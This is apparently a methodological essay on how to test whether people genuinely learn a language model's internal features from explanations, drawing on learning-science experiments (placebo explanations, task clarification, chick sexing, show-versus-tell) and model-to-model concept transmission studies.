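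In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 participants discussed problem-solving strategies with a language model and then had to carry out a solution on their own. A study of features could use the same two stages. People would first discuss a feature's explanation and examples with a model, then identify the feature in new text without the model's help.

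Milička and colleagues never stopped giving feedback, so their study can't show whether people would have stayed accurate without it. Feedback on one pair doesn't reveal the answer to the next, so the improvement was real learning. But people may have needed regular correction to avoid going back to believing that easy-to-read text has a human author. Leaving out feedback on the last few pairs would have tested this with almost no extra work.

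The cues that people used most successfully were also single words, which are unusually easy to remember and find. A learner with a list of 40 words only has to look for them. A feature such as flattery may instead depend on the surrounding sentences, and none of these experiments taught people to recognise how a model responds to context.

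## Why is an improvement hard to credit to the explanation?

A lesson on a feature usually contains more than an explanation. The learner also sees examples, often finds out which guesses were wrong, and spends twenty minutes thinking hard about a kind of text they had never considered. If their score then rises from 60% to 79%, the explanation may have caused all, some or none of the 19-point gain. The explanation effect is the part of the gain that the explanation caused. To measure it, researchers have to compare people whose lessons differ only in the content of the explanation.

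### Practice, feedback and examples

People often do better on a second test simply because they have taken the first. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, Stanley and Webster tested 148 older adults on videos of people lying or telling the truth. One group then learned to notice facial expressions that suggest lying, another learned verbal signs such as a lack of detail, and a third had no training. Both trained groups got better at recognising the signs they had studied. On the second test, however, the untrained group had become more accurate at detecting lies, while the group trained on faces had become less accurate. Including an untrained group allowed the study to show that practice alone could help.

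The second test may also be easier than the first. This could have happened in the chess study, which had only four puzzles per concept in each phase. Researchers can correct for this with counterbalancing, where half the people take test A first and half take test B first. Suppose practice raises scores by four points and B is five points easier than A. People who take A and then B will gain nine points, and people who take B and then A will lose one, so the average gain is four points, the effect of practice. If everyone took A first, an untaught group would gain nine points. Subtracting that from the taught group's gain would still give the effect of the lesson, but researchers who credited all nine points to practice would overestimate its effect by five.

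Feedback can teach even more than practice does. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about pictures, in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*. Each of 280 crowd workers saw 100 images, all paired with the same question, such as "What time is it?" or "Is it raining?". Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some people saw the correct result after every guess. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

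Feedback raised test accuracy from 62.7% to 75.8% for people predicting whether the model would be right, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for people predicting its exact answer. The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves; a display of the parts of the image and words of the question the model attended to; and a Grad-CAM heatmap. None made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw them throughout, only during training, or only during the test without having had feedback.

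The study split 280 people across two tasks and several conditions, so the groups were small. It could have missed a modest benefit from explanations, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the benefit from feedback. If the researchers had compared people who got both feedback and explanations with people who got neither, they would have seen a gain of around 30 points in predicting answers and could easily have credited it to the explanations. A study can control for this by giving both groups the same feedback.

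Most lessons on a feature would show the explanation alongside texts that activate the feature, and people can learn from those texts alone, as the group without heatmaps did in Colin and colleagues' leaf task. The comparison group should therefore see the same examples in the same order. Even then, some of its members will work out an explanation for themselves. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* describes earlier research in which the learners who gained the most from examples produced more and better explanations while studying them. A small difference between the groups may therefore mean that the supplied explanation was poor, or that many people in the comparison group had already thought of it.

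### Effort and empty explanations

An explanation also takes time to read. If one group studies examples for ten minutes and another studies the same examples for ten minutes and an explanation for five, the second group has studied for 50% longer. If the total time is matched, the group with the explanation has less time for examples, so researchers have to choose between the two comparisons. An auditor with a fixed amount of time for each feature would care about the result with total time matched.

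Matching time doesn't guarantee equal effort, because people may concentrate harder when they think they have received something useful. Psychologists have long suggested that a reason can affect people even when it contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, describe an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said only that they had to make copies.

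Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people equally into groups that saw no explanations, real explanations, or placebo explanations, such as the claim that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six who saw real explanations and eight who saw placebos. When choosing a meal for a woman who disliked salad, four people in each explanation group chose the salad the app recommended, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

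The groups were tiny, everyone had a background in IT, and the study measured trust and a feeling of understanding, not learning. Eiband and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a real explanation with a placebo as well as with no explanation, because otherwise they can't tell whether its content made the difference. That recommendation applies to learning too. In experiments on lie detection, bogus training has sometimes made people significantly better at spotting lies than no training, which suggests that the concern extends to accuracy.

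People can also learn more because of what an explanation prompts them to do. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, asked people to study pictures of eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Body shape was a fairly good guide, since three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones. Foot shape was a perfect guide, since all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat feet, but this was harder to notice because each robot's feet were shaped differently.

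Some people had to explain why a robot might be a glorp or a drent. Others spent just as long on a different activity, which varied between experiments. The table shows how many people afterwards reported the foot rule.

| What the comparison group did | People in each group | Found the rule after explaining | Found the rule in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the robots | 75 | 26 (35%) | 6 (8%) |
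| Thought aloud | 120 | 48 (40%) | 16 (13%) |
| Studied freely | 60 | 17 (28%) | 8 (13%) |

Asking people in these experiments to come up with an explanation, without giving them one, made them two to four times as likely to find the rule. The effect can't come from speaking or writing, since describing and thinking aloud involve those too. It also didn't come from looking harder at the feet, because people mentioned the feet more often when they described the robots than when they explained them. A later study, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, separated thinking of possible rules from judging them, and found that explaining helps people think of the rules.

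Someone who reads that a feature stands for flattery will naturally ask why each example counts as flattery, and asking this may be part of how they learn. To control for this, researchers could ask everyone, with or without an explanation, to write a sentence about why each example activates the feature. This would also even out the difference between people who try to explain the examples on their own and people who don't. In the free-study group, 23 of the 60 people said they had been trying to explain the categories without being asked.

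However, asking everyone to explain can make some features harder to learn. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation*, found that explaining leads people to look for broad patterns, which makes learning harder when the pattern has exceptions. Many features probably have exceptions, like the Arabic-script feature that failed to activate on some cases of "al-". For such a feature, people who write explanations might settle on a neat rule and do worse than people who only look at the examples. An experiment on several features could test this by asking only half the learners to explain.

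### Finding out what the test is about

Suppose a feature activates on sarcasm. Researchers first show people some texts and ask whether "feature 4,192" is active in each one. People can only guess, so they score about 50%. The researchers then tell them that the feature represents sarcasm, and they score 90%. That gain is as large as any in the experiments so far, but the participants already understood sarcasm and scored badly at first only because they hadn't been told what the feature represented.

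This is task clarification, probably the biggest threat to any claim that people have *learned* a feature from its explanation. The other causes tend to add a few points to a gain, but task clarification can produce nearly all of it. It is also most likely with the features that researchers prefer to demonstrate, because those tend to match a familiar idea. The programmer who recognises a base64 feature as soon as they hear the word "base64" is an extreme case.

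Task clarification is useful in practice. An auditor who sees feature 4,192 activate needs to know that it means sarcasm, even though the auditor already knows what sarcasm is. But a study of such features can't show that people can learn a new concept from a model, which is what would matter for the machine-unique concepts that concern Kim. A 40-point gain alone doesn't show whether people learned a new concept or only which familiar concept a feature represents.

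The best control is a group that hears only the feature's name. Suppose researchers teach three features, telling one group only the name and another the full explanation. The first feature activates on sarcasm in general. The second activates on sarcasm about products but not about people. The third activates on litotes, which is understatement by denying the opposite, as in "not bad" or "no small achievement". The scores in this table are invented.

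| Feature | Before teaching | After hearing the name | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 50% | 89% | 90% |
| Sarcasm about products only | 50% | 72% | 87% |
| Litotes | 50% | 52% | 84% |

For the first feature, the name alone produces nearly all of the gain, so the gain is task clarification. For the second, people told only "sarcasm" have the right general idea but wrongly say "yes" to sarcasm about people. The full explanation corrects this, and the extra 15 points reflect a real change in which examples they accept.

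The result for litotes is harder to interpret. Few people know the word, so the name alone hardly helps, and people given the full explanation score 32 points higher. They may not have learned a new concept, though. Most English speakers already understand phrases like "not bad", and the explanation may only have told them which familiar pattern to look for. Although a name-only group can show that a name was enough, a low score in that group doesn't show that people lacked the concept.

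An intruder task before teaching would help show whether people can already perceive the feature. If they can pick out the one sentence without litotes from a set of five, they already perceive the difference in some way, even if they have no word for it and may not have exactly the right concept. If they fail before teaching but succeed on new sets afterwards, that would be better evidence that the lesson changed what they notice.

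In a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people without feedback predicted the VQA model's exact answer only 21.3% of the time. Someone who always gave the model's most common answer to their question would have been right 31.4% of the time. People did worse because they didn't know which of the model's 1,000 possible answers it tended to use. For "What time is it?", they might guess a clock time, while the model typically answered something like "daytime". Feedback corrected this within a few images, without anyone having to learn what daytime looks like.

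So about ten of the 30 points gained from feedback could have come from repeating a single answer. More could have come from knowing the model's usual answers and using the picture to choose among them. People also seem to have learned something about how the model worked. For example, when it had to say how many people were in a picture, they realised that the model was bad at counting and relied on the general layout of the scene. The study can't separate these parts of the gain, but it could have done so by including another group that saw a list of the model's usual answers to the question and got no feedback.

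Asking people to explain why a robot is a glorp can also clarify the task in a subtler way, by suggesting that there is a reason to find. In their second and third experiments, Williams and Lombrozo therefore told everyone in advance that they would have to classify new robots. In the third, they also asked how likely it was that a single characteristic separated the two types. The average answer was 38% among people who had explained and 42% among those who had studied freely, so the instruction to explain doesn't seem to have worked by revealing that a rule existed.

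For model features, practice on an unrelated feature before the first test would remove much of this problem. Everyone could learn to detect a feature such as mentions of food, and find out that one activating word is enough, that passing mentions count, and roughly how often the answer is "yes". Any later gain on sarcasm then couldn't come from learning how the test works.

Researchers could go further and give everyone the feature's name before the first test. The people learning about sarcasm would then start at around 89%, and only improvement beyond that would count as a gain. This design works well for long explanations with conditions and exceptions. It makes little sense for the short labels that most features have, because there would be nothing left to teach.

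### Shortcuts through the explanation

An explanation can raise scores by supplying words to look for. If a description of legal language mentions "shall" and "hereby", a reader can search for those words and ignore everything else, much as students in the fake-review study memorised "Chicago". This is a fault unless the feature activates only on those words, in which case the reader has learned it exactly.

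Williams and Lombrozo faced the same problem with their robots, because people could classify many of the new ones by remembering particular foot shapes. They added robots with unfamiliar feet, which people could classify only by whether the feet were pointy or flat. People who had explained did better on these too. An equivalent test for text would use legal sentences that contain none of the words in the explanation, and ordinary sentences that do contain them. A group that gets only the list of words would show how well people can do just by searching for them.

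General descriptions of a feature, like heatmaps, can give away the answers to a test. Suppose a language model writes a description after reading the same excerpts that researchers later use in the test. It might write "bridges, often in fog" because fog happens to appear in several of them. People who read this would do better on those excerpts than on others. To prevent this, researchers should base explanations on one set of texts and test people on another. To check whether heatmaps give away answers, they can also show some people only the highlighting, with the text blanked out, and see whether they do better than chance.

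A confident explanation may also make people more likely to say "yes". Scoring with d′ removes most of this effect, so the experiment doesn't need an extra group to account for it.

### Changing only how correct the explanation is

One recent experiment held nearly all these causes constant and varied the content of the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each in Class A or Class B. Part of every line was random, and the researchers had added a peak to the lines in Class A and a valley to those in Class B. The added peak or valley covered 15% of the line's length and was placed at random. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily spot the added one without help.

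Each explanation was a heatmap over the line. Fully correct explanations highlighted the stretch that contained the added peak or valley. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues slid the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch, but otherwise kept its appearance the same. They could set the correctness this precisely because they used the rule about peaks and valleys instead of a real AI. With a real model, they would have had to estimate it.

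They randomly assigned each person to one level of correctness. People did 20 training trials, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, then 20 test trials without the answers. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, people described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy at test | Described the right pattern |
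|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy depended on how correct the heatmaps were. It was significantly lower with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with the fully correct ones, and the drop from 85% to 70% was also significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a margin of error from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

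Scores hardly changed between the 70% and 55% heatmaps, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. They suggest there may be a threshold below which making an explanation less correct does no further harm. A simpler reason is that scores had little room to fall. People with the 70% heatmaps were already within five points of chance, so losing ten more would have meant being wrong more often than right.

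People's results also varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the rest stayed close to chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. In a study of features, an average gain of 19 points could mean that half the learners gained 38 points and the other half gained nothing.

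Only 12 of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of the other 11 may have known what to look for without being able to put it into words, and short written answers are hard to judge. People's opinions of their own understanding were again unreliable. With the 55% heatmaps, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than chance.

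The differences between the four groups must come from where the heatmap pointed. All four had the same training, the same feedback and heatmaps that looked the same, so none of those can explain the differences. A placebo effect can't explain them either, since everyone had an explanation and nobody knew how correct it was. The position of the highlighting didn't give away the answer, because the peak or valley was equally likely to be anywhere, so people still had to look at the line underneath.

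However, the experiment doesn't show how much a correct explanation helps compared with no explanation, because every group had one. The group with 55% correctness can't stand in for a group without a heatmap, because a displaced heatmap may draw people's attention to the wrong part of the line, and people without one might have done better. If so, the 16.5-point difference between the best and worst explanations would include harm from the bad ones as well as help from the good ones.

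The heatmap was visible during the test, so the experiment also measured how well people could use an explanation, rather than what they remembered of it. The experiment did not test people before training, but their accuracy during training is some evidence that they learned. Average accuracy in the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh trial, while the other groups' averages never were.

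Unclear instructions may also have limited the scores. They didn't tell people to look at the shape of the line under the highlighting, which was what people had to work out. Across all the groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas when asked about the AI's pattern. One more sentence of instructions might have helped some of them more than a better heatmap.

A written explanation of a feature can be wrong in more ways than a heatmap can. It may be too broad, leave out an exception or name the wrong concept, and there is no obvious way to measure whether it is 70% correct. Researchers could still copy the design by taking an accurate explanation, replacing one true condition with a false one of the same length, and comparing the people who learn from each version.

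### An experiment that separates the causes

No single comparison group can account for every rival cause, but several groups together can account for most of them. The following example uses invented scores. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, and everyone takes a test before and after the lesson. Half of each group takes test A first, and the other half takes test B first. Nobody sees an explanation during either test.

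| Group | Before | After | Gain | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 60% | 64% | 4 | |
| Examples with feedback | 60% | 71% | 11 | 7 |
| Examples with feedback, plus an irrelevant explanation | 60% | 73% | 13 | 2 |
| Examples with feedback, plus the true explanation | 60% | 79% | 19 | 6 |

The untaught group gains four points from taking the test twice. Examples with feedback add another seven. The irrelevant explanation adds two, which could come from extra effort, extra reading time or believing that one has been helped. The remaining six points are the effect of the relevant explanation. A study with only the group given the relevant explanation would have reported a gain of 19 points, about three times the explanation's actual effect.

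A true explanation of some other feature, matched for length and style, makes a convincing placebo, but it may send people searching for the wrong thing. That would lower the score in the third row and make the true explanation look better than it is. A general passage about how researchers find features would be safer, because it sounds relevant but doesn't describe any of them. The group given the irrelevant explanation scored two points higher than the group given only examples, which is mildly reassuring, though extra effort could have raised their scores enough to hide some harm.

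Comparing these four groups still doesn't separate task clarification from learning a concept. That requires a fifth group, which gets the examples with feedback, the feature's name, and enough general text to match the length of the true explanation. If this group reached 77%, the name would account for four of the six points and the rest of the explanation for two. If it reached only 73%, all six points would come from the rest of the explanation.

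Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If people could choose their lesson, the keenest might pick the one with the explanation, and they would probably have learned more from any lesson. Equal starting scores don't fix this, because people who start at the same level can still learn at different speeds. If the groups are small, random assignment can still put more of the fast learners in one group by chance.

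Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they calculated would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. On the same assumptions, detecting a six-point effect of the explanation would take about 100 people per group, and detecting the two-point placebo effect of the irrelevant explanation would take more than 900. The numbers needed would probably be higher, because scores in their group with fully correct heatmaps varied more than they had assumed. Testing several features per person and adjusting for each person's score on the first test would reduce them. A study of ordinary size might detect the effect of the explanation but would be unlikely to measure the placebo effect accurately.

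Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study before collecting the data. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding participants. A feature-learning study would especially need this because it allows so many comparisons. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and with three scores for each, such as accuracy, d′ and speed of learning, there are 30 comparisons. Even if no lesson had any effect, one or two of them would be expected to reach significance at the 5% level by chance. The plan should name the main comparison, which here would be between the true explanation and the irrelevant one.

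Splitting the 19 points into four, seven, two and six assumes that the effects add up, so that each would be the same size whatever else was in the lesson. They may not. Examples and explanations often teach the same thing, and someone who has already learned it from one will gain less from the other. Two further groups that get no examples would show whether this happens. Suppose that people reach 65% with only the irrelevant explanation and 76% with only the true one:

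| | Irrelevant explanation | True explanation | Effect of the true content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 65% | 76% | 11 |
| With examples and feedback | 73% | 79% | 6 |

Without the true explanation, the examples add eight points. If the effects added up, people with both the examples and the true explanation would have reached 65 + 8 + 11 = 84%, but they reached only 79%. The true explanation therefore adds 11 points for people without examples and six points for people with them. Neither figure is the one correct value, because the credit each part of a lesson gets depends on the order in which researchers add the parts.

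The effects can also strengthen each other. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) varied whether people had to explain the categories they were learning and whether the category names were informative enough to connect with what people already knew. They report that explaining and informative names together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, naming a feature "sarcasm" might help only a little if people just read the name, but much more if they use it to work out why each example activates the feature.

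Whether effects add up depends on the scale. In percentage points, the examples with feedback seem to help slightly more than the true explanation (seven points against six). In d′, the gain from each is about 0.39 if the people in these groups have no leaning towards "yes" or "no", because a point is harder to gain at 75% than at 65%. Comparing the true and irrelevant explanations directly avoids most of these difficulties. It gives the effect of the explanation's content for people who also have examples and feedback, without requiring any assumption about what the other parts of the lesson would have done on their own.

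## Which features can be taught in words, and which need practice?

An explanation that adds six points to people's scores on average might add 20 for one feature and nothing for another. Psychologists have long studied a similar difference between picture categories that people can sort by following a rule and those that seem to take practice. Their work gives some idea of which features a sentence could teach.

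### Categories with and without a usable rule

Many of these experiments use patches of light and dark stripes that vary in width and tilt. In a rule-based category, only one of the two matters. *Toward a dual-learning systems model of speech category learning* gives an example where wide stripes belong to category A and narrow stripes to category B. Someone who hears this rule can sort the patches at once, as long as they ignore the tilt.

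In an information-integration category of striped patches, membership depends on stripe width and tilt together. For example, a patch might belong to A if its stripes are wide relative to their tilt. This rule has an exact formula, but the formula would hardly help anyone looking at a patch, because people can't weigh a width against an angle by eye. To teach a category in words, the rule must also be one that people can apply.

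A person who notices only some of the cues can still do fairly well. Suppose a category depends on k unrelated cues that count equally, that each cue follows a bell curve, and that half of all items belong to the category. Someone who judges perfectly by m of the cues and ignores the rest will be right this often:

share correct = 1 − arccos(√(m/k)) ÷ 180°

A learner who knows one cue out of two is right 75% of the time. Knowing one out of ten gives 60%, and knowing five out of ten gives 75%. An explanation that names half the cues could therefore produce a respectable gain and still leave the learner wrong a quarter of the time. A real example is the fake-review classifier, which added up the weights of all the words in a review. A student who memorised "Chicago" had learned one cue among many.

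The best-known theory of how people learn these categories is COVIS (competition between verbal and implicit systems), which proposes that people have two ways of learning. *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* describes an explicit system that tries out simple rules and holds them in working memory, and a procedural system that gradually links what a person sees to a response. According to *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems*, which draws on work by Ashby, Maddox and others, the explicit system is best for categories that people can easily describe, and the procedural system for the rest. The procedural system depends on feedback.

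Researchers disagree about whether there are two systems. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* calls this perhaps the most enduring dispute in the field, and *REFRESH* presents a model with only one system. The dispute matters for teaching features because COVIS implies that some categories require practice, however good the explanation is. If people instead learn everything through a single explicit system, a good enough explanation might help with any category.

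It is also unclear how well either view applies to text, since COVIS concerns only vision. A feature for "shall" in contracts is clearly rule-based, but a feature for flattery might depend on how strong the praise is, whether the person praised deserves it and what the writer wants from them. Readers may already combine such signs without effort, in which case they would need far less practice than for the stripes.

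### Sexing day-old chicks

Some skills seem to need practice only because nobody has found the words to teach them. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, and professional sexers can sort about 1,000 an hour by glancing at the chicks' genitals. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim not to know how they decide.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked Heimer Carlson to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 published pictures. Carlson had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers then noticed that the bump bulged outwards in males and was pointed or flat in females. Biederman had studied the same pictures on and off for almost twenty years without seeing this.

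Thirty-six people with no experience sorted the pictures by sex, in random order and without feedback. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained, with a few sketches, where to find the bump and what shapes to look for. When they sorted the pictures again, their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. If they had no bias towards either answer, their d′ rose from about 0.5 to 2.0. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1% among people who didn't read the sheet, so practice can't explain the gain.

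The novices' mistakes are even better evidence that they had learned the experts' cue. Before they read the sheet, how difficult they found each picture had a correlation of only 0.21 with how difficult five professional sexers found it. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.82.

The two groups of novices came from different universities, so the researchers did not assign people at random. They also worked out the rule from the 18 pictures used in the test, so it may fit those better than new ones. Neither problem is likely to explain a 28-point difference between the groups' changes.

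The professionals' average of 72% on the pictures understates what they had learned in 24 years of experience. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape better. The professionals estimated that they were about 99.4% accurate at work. They thought it had taken them 2.4 months on average to reach 95%, and two to six years to reach their best, partly because they had to learn the rare types. Reading the sheet for a minute might save a trainee much of the early practice, but there is no evidence that it could replace the later years.

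A feature might similarly have a simple rule that covers most cases, plus exceptions that people can learn only from examples. The sheet also worked because people could already tell a bulge from a flat surface and only needed to know where to look.

### Telling compared with showing

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether words teach better than demonstrations, and whether the answer depends on how complex the concept is. Their 416 participants worked in pairs, with one teacher and one learner. The learner moved around a screen collecting shapes, each worth plus or minus one point. The shapes were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After every round, some teachers sent the learner a written message, while others played the same round themselves as the learner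 watched.

In the simplest version, a single property such as colour decided the value. In the intermediate version, a combination of two properties did, and one teacher described such a concept as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The most complex version involved all three properties. After ten rounds, learners had to give the value of each of the eight kinds.

Learners did better with written messages than with demonstrations, and the advantage grew with the complexity of the concept. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages for the simplest concepts, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, someone who saw their teacher collect mostly triangles might decide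 that all triangles were good.

A second experiment, with 568 people, showed that the messages worked because they described the shapes' properties. Some teachers could see only where the good and bad shapes were, not their colour, shape or fill. These teachers could not describe the rule, so they wrote about positions on the screen, such as the top left corner. Their learners did much worse than those whose teachers could see the properties. Hiding the properties made little difference to demonstrations, because teachers could still collect the good shapes.

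A language model's description of a feature should teach people more than examples do if the model has correctly identified the property that activates the feature, especially when the feature has several conditions. But if the model has only a collection of passages and has misidentified what they share, people might learn more from the passages.

These experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of words over examples. Sumers and colleagues built every concept from properties that have common English names. In three quarters of the demonstrations, the teacher simply earned the highest possible score by collecting good shapes and avoiding bad ones. To show a concept's boundary, a teacher would choose pairs that differ in one property, like the near misses that a feature test needs.

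### Passing a concept from one model to another

Testing thousands of concepts on people would be very expensive. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,270 concepts by having one language model pass them to another. The concepts, typically ones like "joke ends with surprise", were criteria for judging text in fields such as humour, peer review and patents, and did not come from inside a model.

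In the paper, a transmitter model sends a receiver model a message, which is a prompt that describes a concept. The concept's articulability is how well the receiver recovers it. The upper bound is how well the receiver would do with the best possible message and models of unlimited ability.

To measure this, the transmitter follows a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of jokes yes or no. The receiver sees the jokes and their labels but not the prompt, and writes a prompt of its own that would produce the same labels. The transmitter then labels new jokes using each prompt in turn. If m is the set of labels from the original prompt and m′ the set from the reconstructed one, the score is their mutual information:

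I(m; m′) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))]

The sum covers the four combinations of yes and no, where a is the label from the original prompt and b is the label from the reconstruction. If half the labels are yes and the two prompts agree on 80% of the jokes, the score is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. In one actual comparison, covering 55 concepts, the score was only 0.052 bits, which would mean agreement on about 63% of texts if half the labels were yes.

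Unlike a student in a lesson, the receiver never reads the original description and has to work one out from labelled examples. For a person, this would test naming a concept more than recognising it from an explanation. The receiver can also score well with the wrong concept, for example if the transmitter actually labelled the longer jokes "yes" and the receiver worked out that rule.

Spangher and colleagues also had to make sure that a concept didn't fail because of a badly written message. They assembled prompts from short fragments, such as "no filler words" for concise writing, and kept the ones that helped. To estimate how many useful fragments they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals:

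missing fragments ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1))

Here f₁ is the number of fragments the search found once and f₂ the number it found twice. If it found ten once and four twice, about nine are missing. The estimate covers only fragments that this kind of search can find, so a better message of some other kind could still exist.

The researchers then repeated the test with 14 open models of different sizes to see how scores varied with model capability. For comparison, they used simple planted rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They set a threshold based on how well their three best models transmitted these rules.

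| Category | Concepts | As models became more capable | Typical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | 321 | Scores levelled off at the threshold or above | Setup and punchline, endings |
| Rising | 884 | Scores were still increasing | Coherence of a story's world, match between claims and evidence |
| Bounded | 65 | Scores levelled off below the threshold | Comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

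Concepts that depend on one part of a text were more common in the first category, while concepts that depend on the structure of a whole text were more common among those with rising scores. This suggests that a feature visible in a single sentence should be easier to put into words than one that depends on a whole document. However, the rising concepts are only predicted to reach the threshold, and their scores might level off too.

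The 65 bounded concepts remained below the threshold when the researchers tried GPT-5.6, a far more capable model, and when they gave the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30. Spangher and colleagues also added four examples to the messages for 449 concepts, but this didn't help much. With one model, 42 concepts improved by more than the measurement noise, and with another, 43 did. Only four improved with both, about as many as expected by chance. Four examples are far fewer than hundreds of practice trials with feedback, so this result is weak evidence of what practice could do for a person.

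Only 23% of the bounded concepts, or about 15, concern identity and social groups by the paper's count, although it concludes that these are their main subjects. That share is still larger than in the other categories. Some concepts' categories are also uncertain, as 163 of the 1,270 had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same category when the researchers resampled the data. In one follow-up test, Llama-70B scored higher on the bounded concepts (0.076 bits) than on the full set (0.043 bits), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bounded concepts are the most difficult to transmit.

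The bounds apply to the models, not to people. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 bounded concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of these (76%). Annotators who had to say whom a dark-humour meme was mocking reached a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 reaching or rising concepts for which such studies exist, including how much a joke makes people laugh.

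Agreement among people doesn't show that words taught them the concept. The meme annotators had training, and most people learn what satire is long before they join a study. No person acted as a receiver in the experiment, so it doesn't show which of these concepts a newcomer could learn from a description.

### New words for machine concepts

Some concepts may instead be hard to explain because the language lacks a word for them. Hewitt and colleagues take this view, and want to give machine concepts new names instead of borrowing familiar ones. They think a good new word has to be specific enough to tell people something and general enough to be worth reusing, as "doomscroll" is. The learner also has to be able to grasp the concept with help.

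Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that people would struggle to communicate if they had no word for "house" and had to describe one each time. This is a good argument for having a word once people understand the concept, but a weaker argument that they need the word to learn it, since the long description could serve as the lesson.

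Teaching a feature under a made-up name might prevent mistakes, because people who learn it as "flattery" may rely on what they already mean by that word and pay less attention to the examples. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same explanation with different names and comparing how often each group reports the feature when it is absent.

The follow-up experiments taught new words to language models. In Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the student was Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The researchers added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consisted of questions followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and answers that showed the concept. The concepts included flattery,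 wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. To score the result, the researchers measured how far the word moved the model's answers from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training examples − usual score)

The average over seven concepts was 92%. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its replies by putting them in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

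Some of those synonyms make no sense to people. When the new word stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though the researchers had at first taken the synonym for a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma gave a few clipped phrases that listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that asking outright for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

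The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It would be useless as an explanation for people, who would have no reason to connect the word with short answers. A description can therefore have the intended effect on a model and still teach people nothing. Neither paper reports trying to teach any of these words to a person, so the claim that new words would help people understand machine concepts remains untested.

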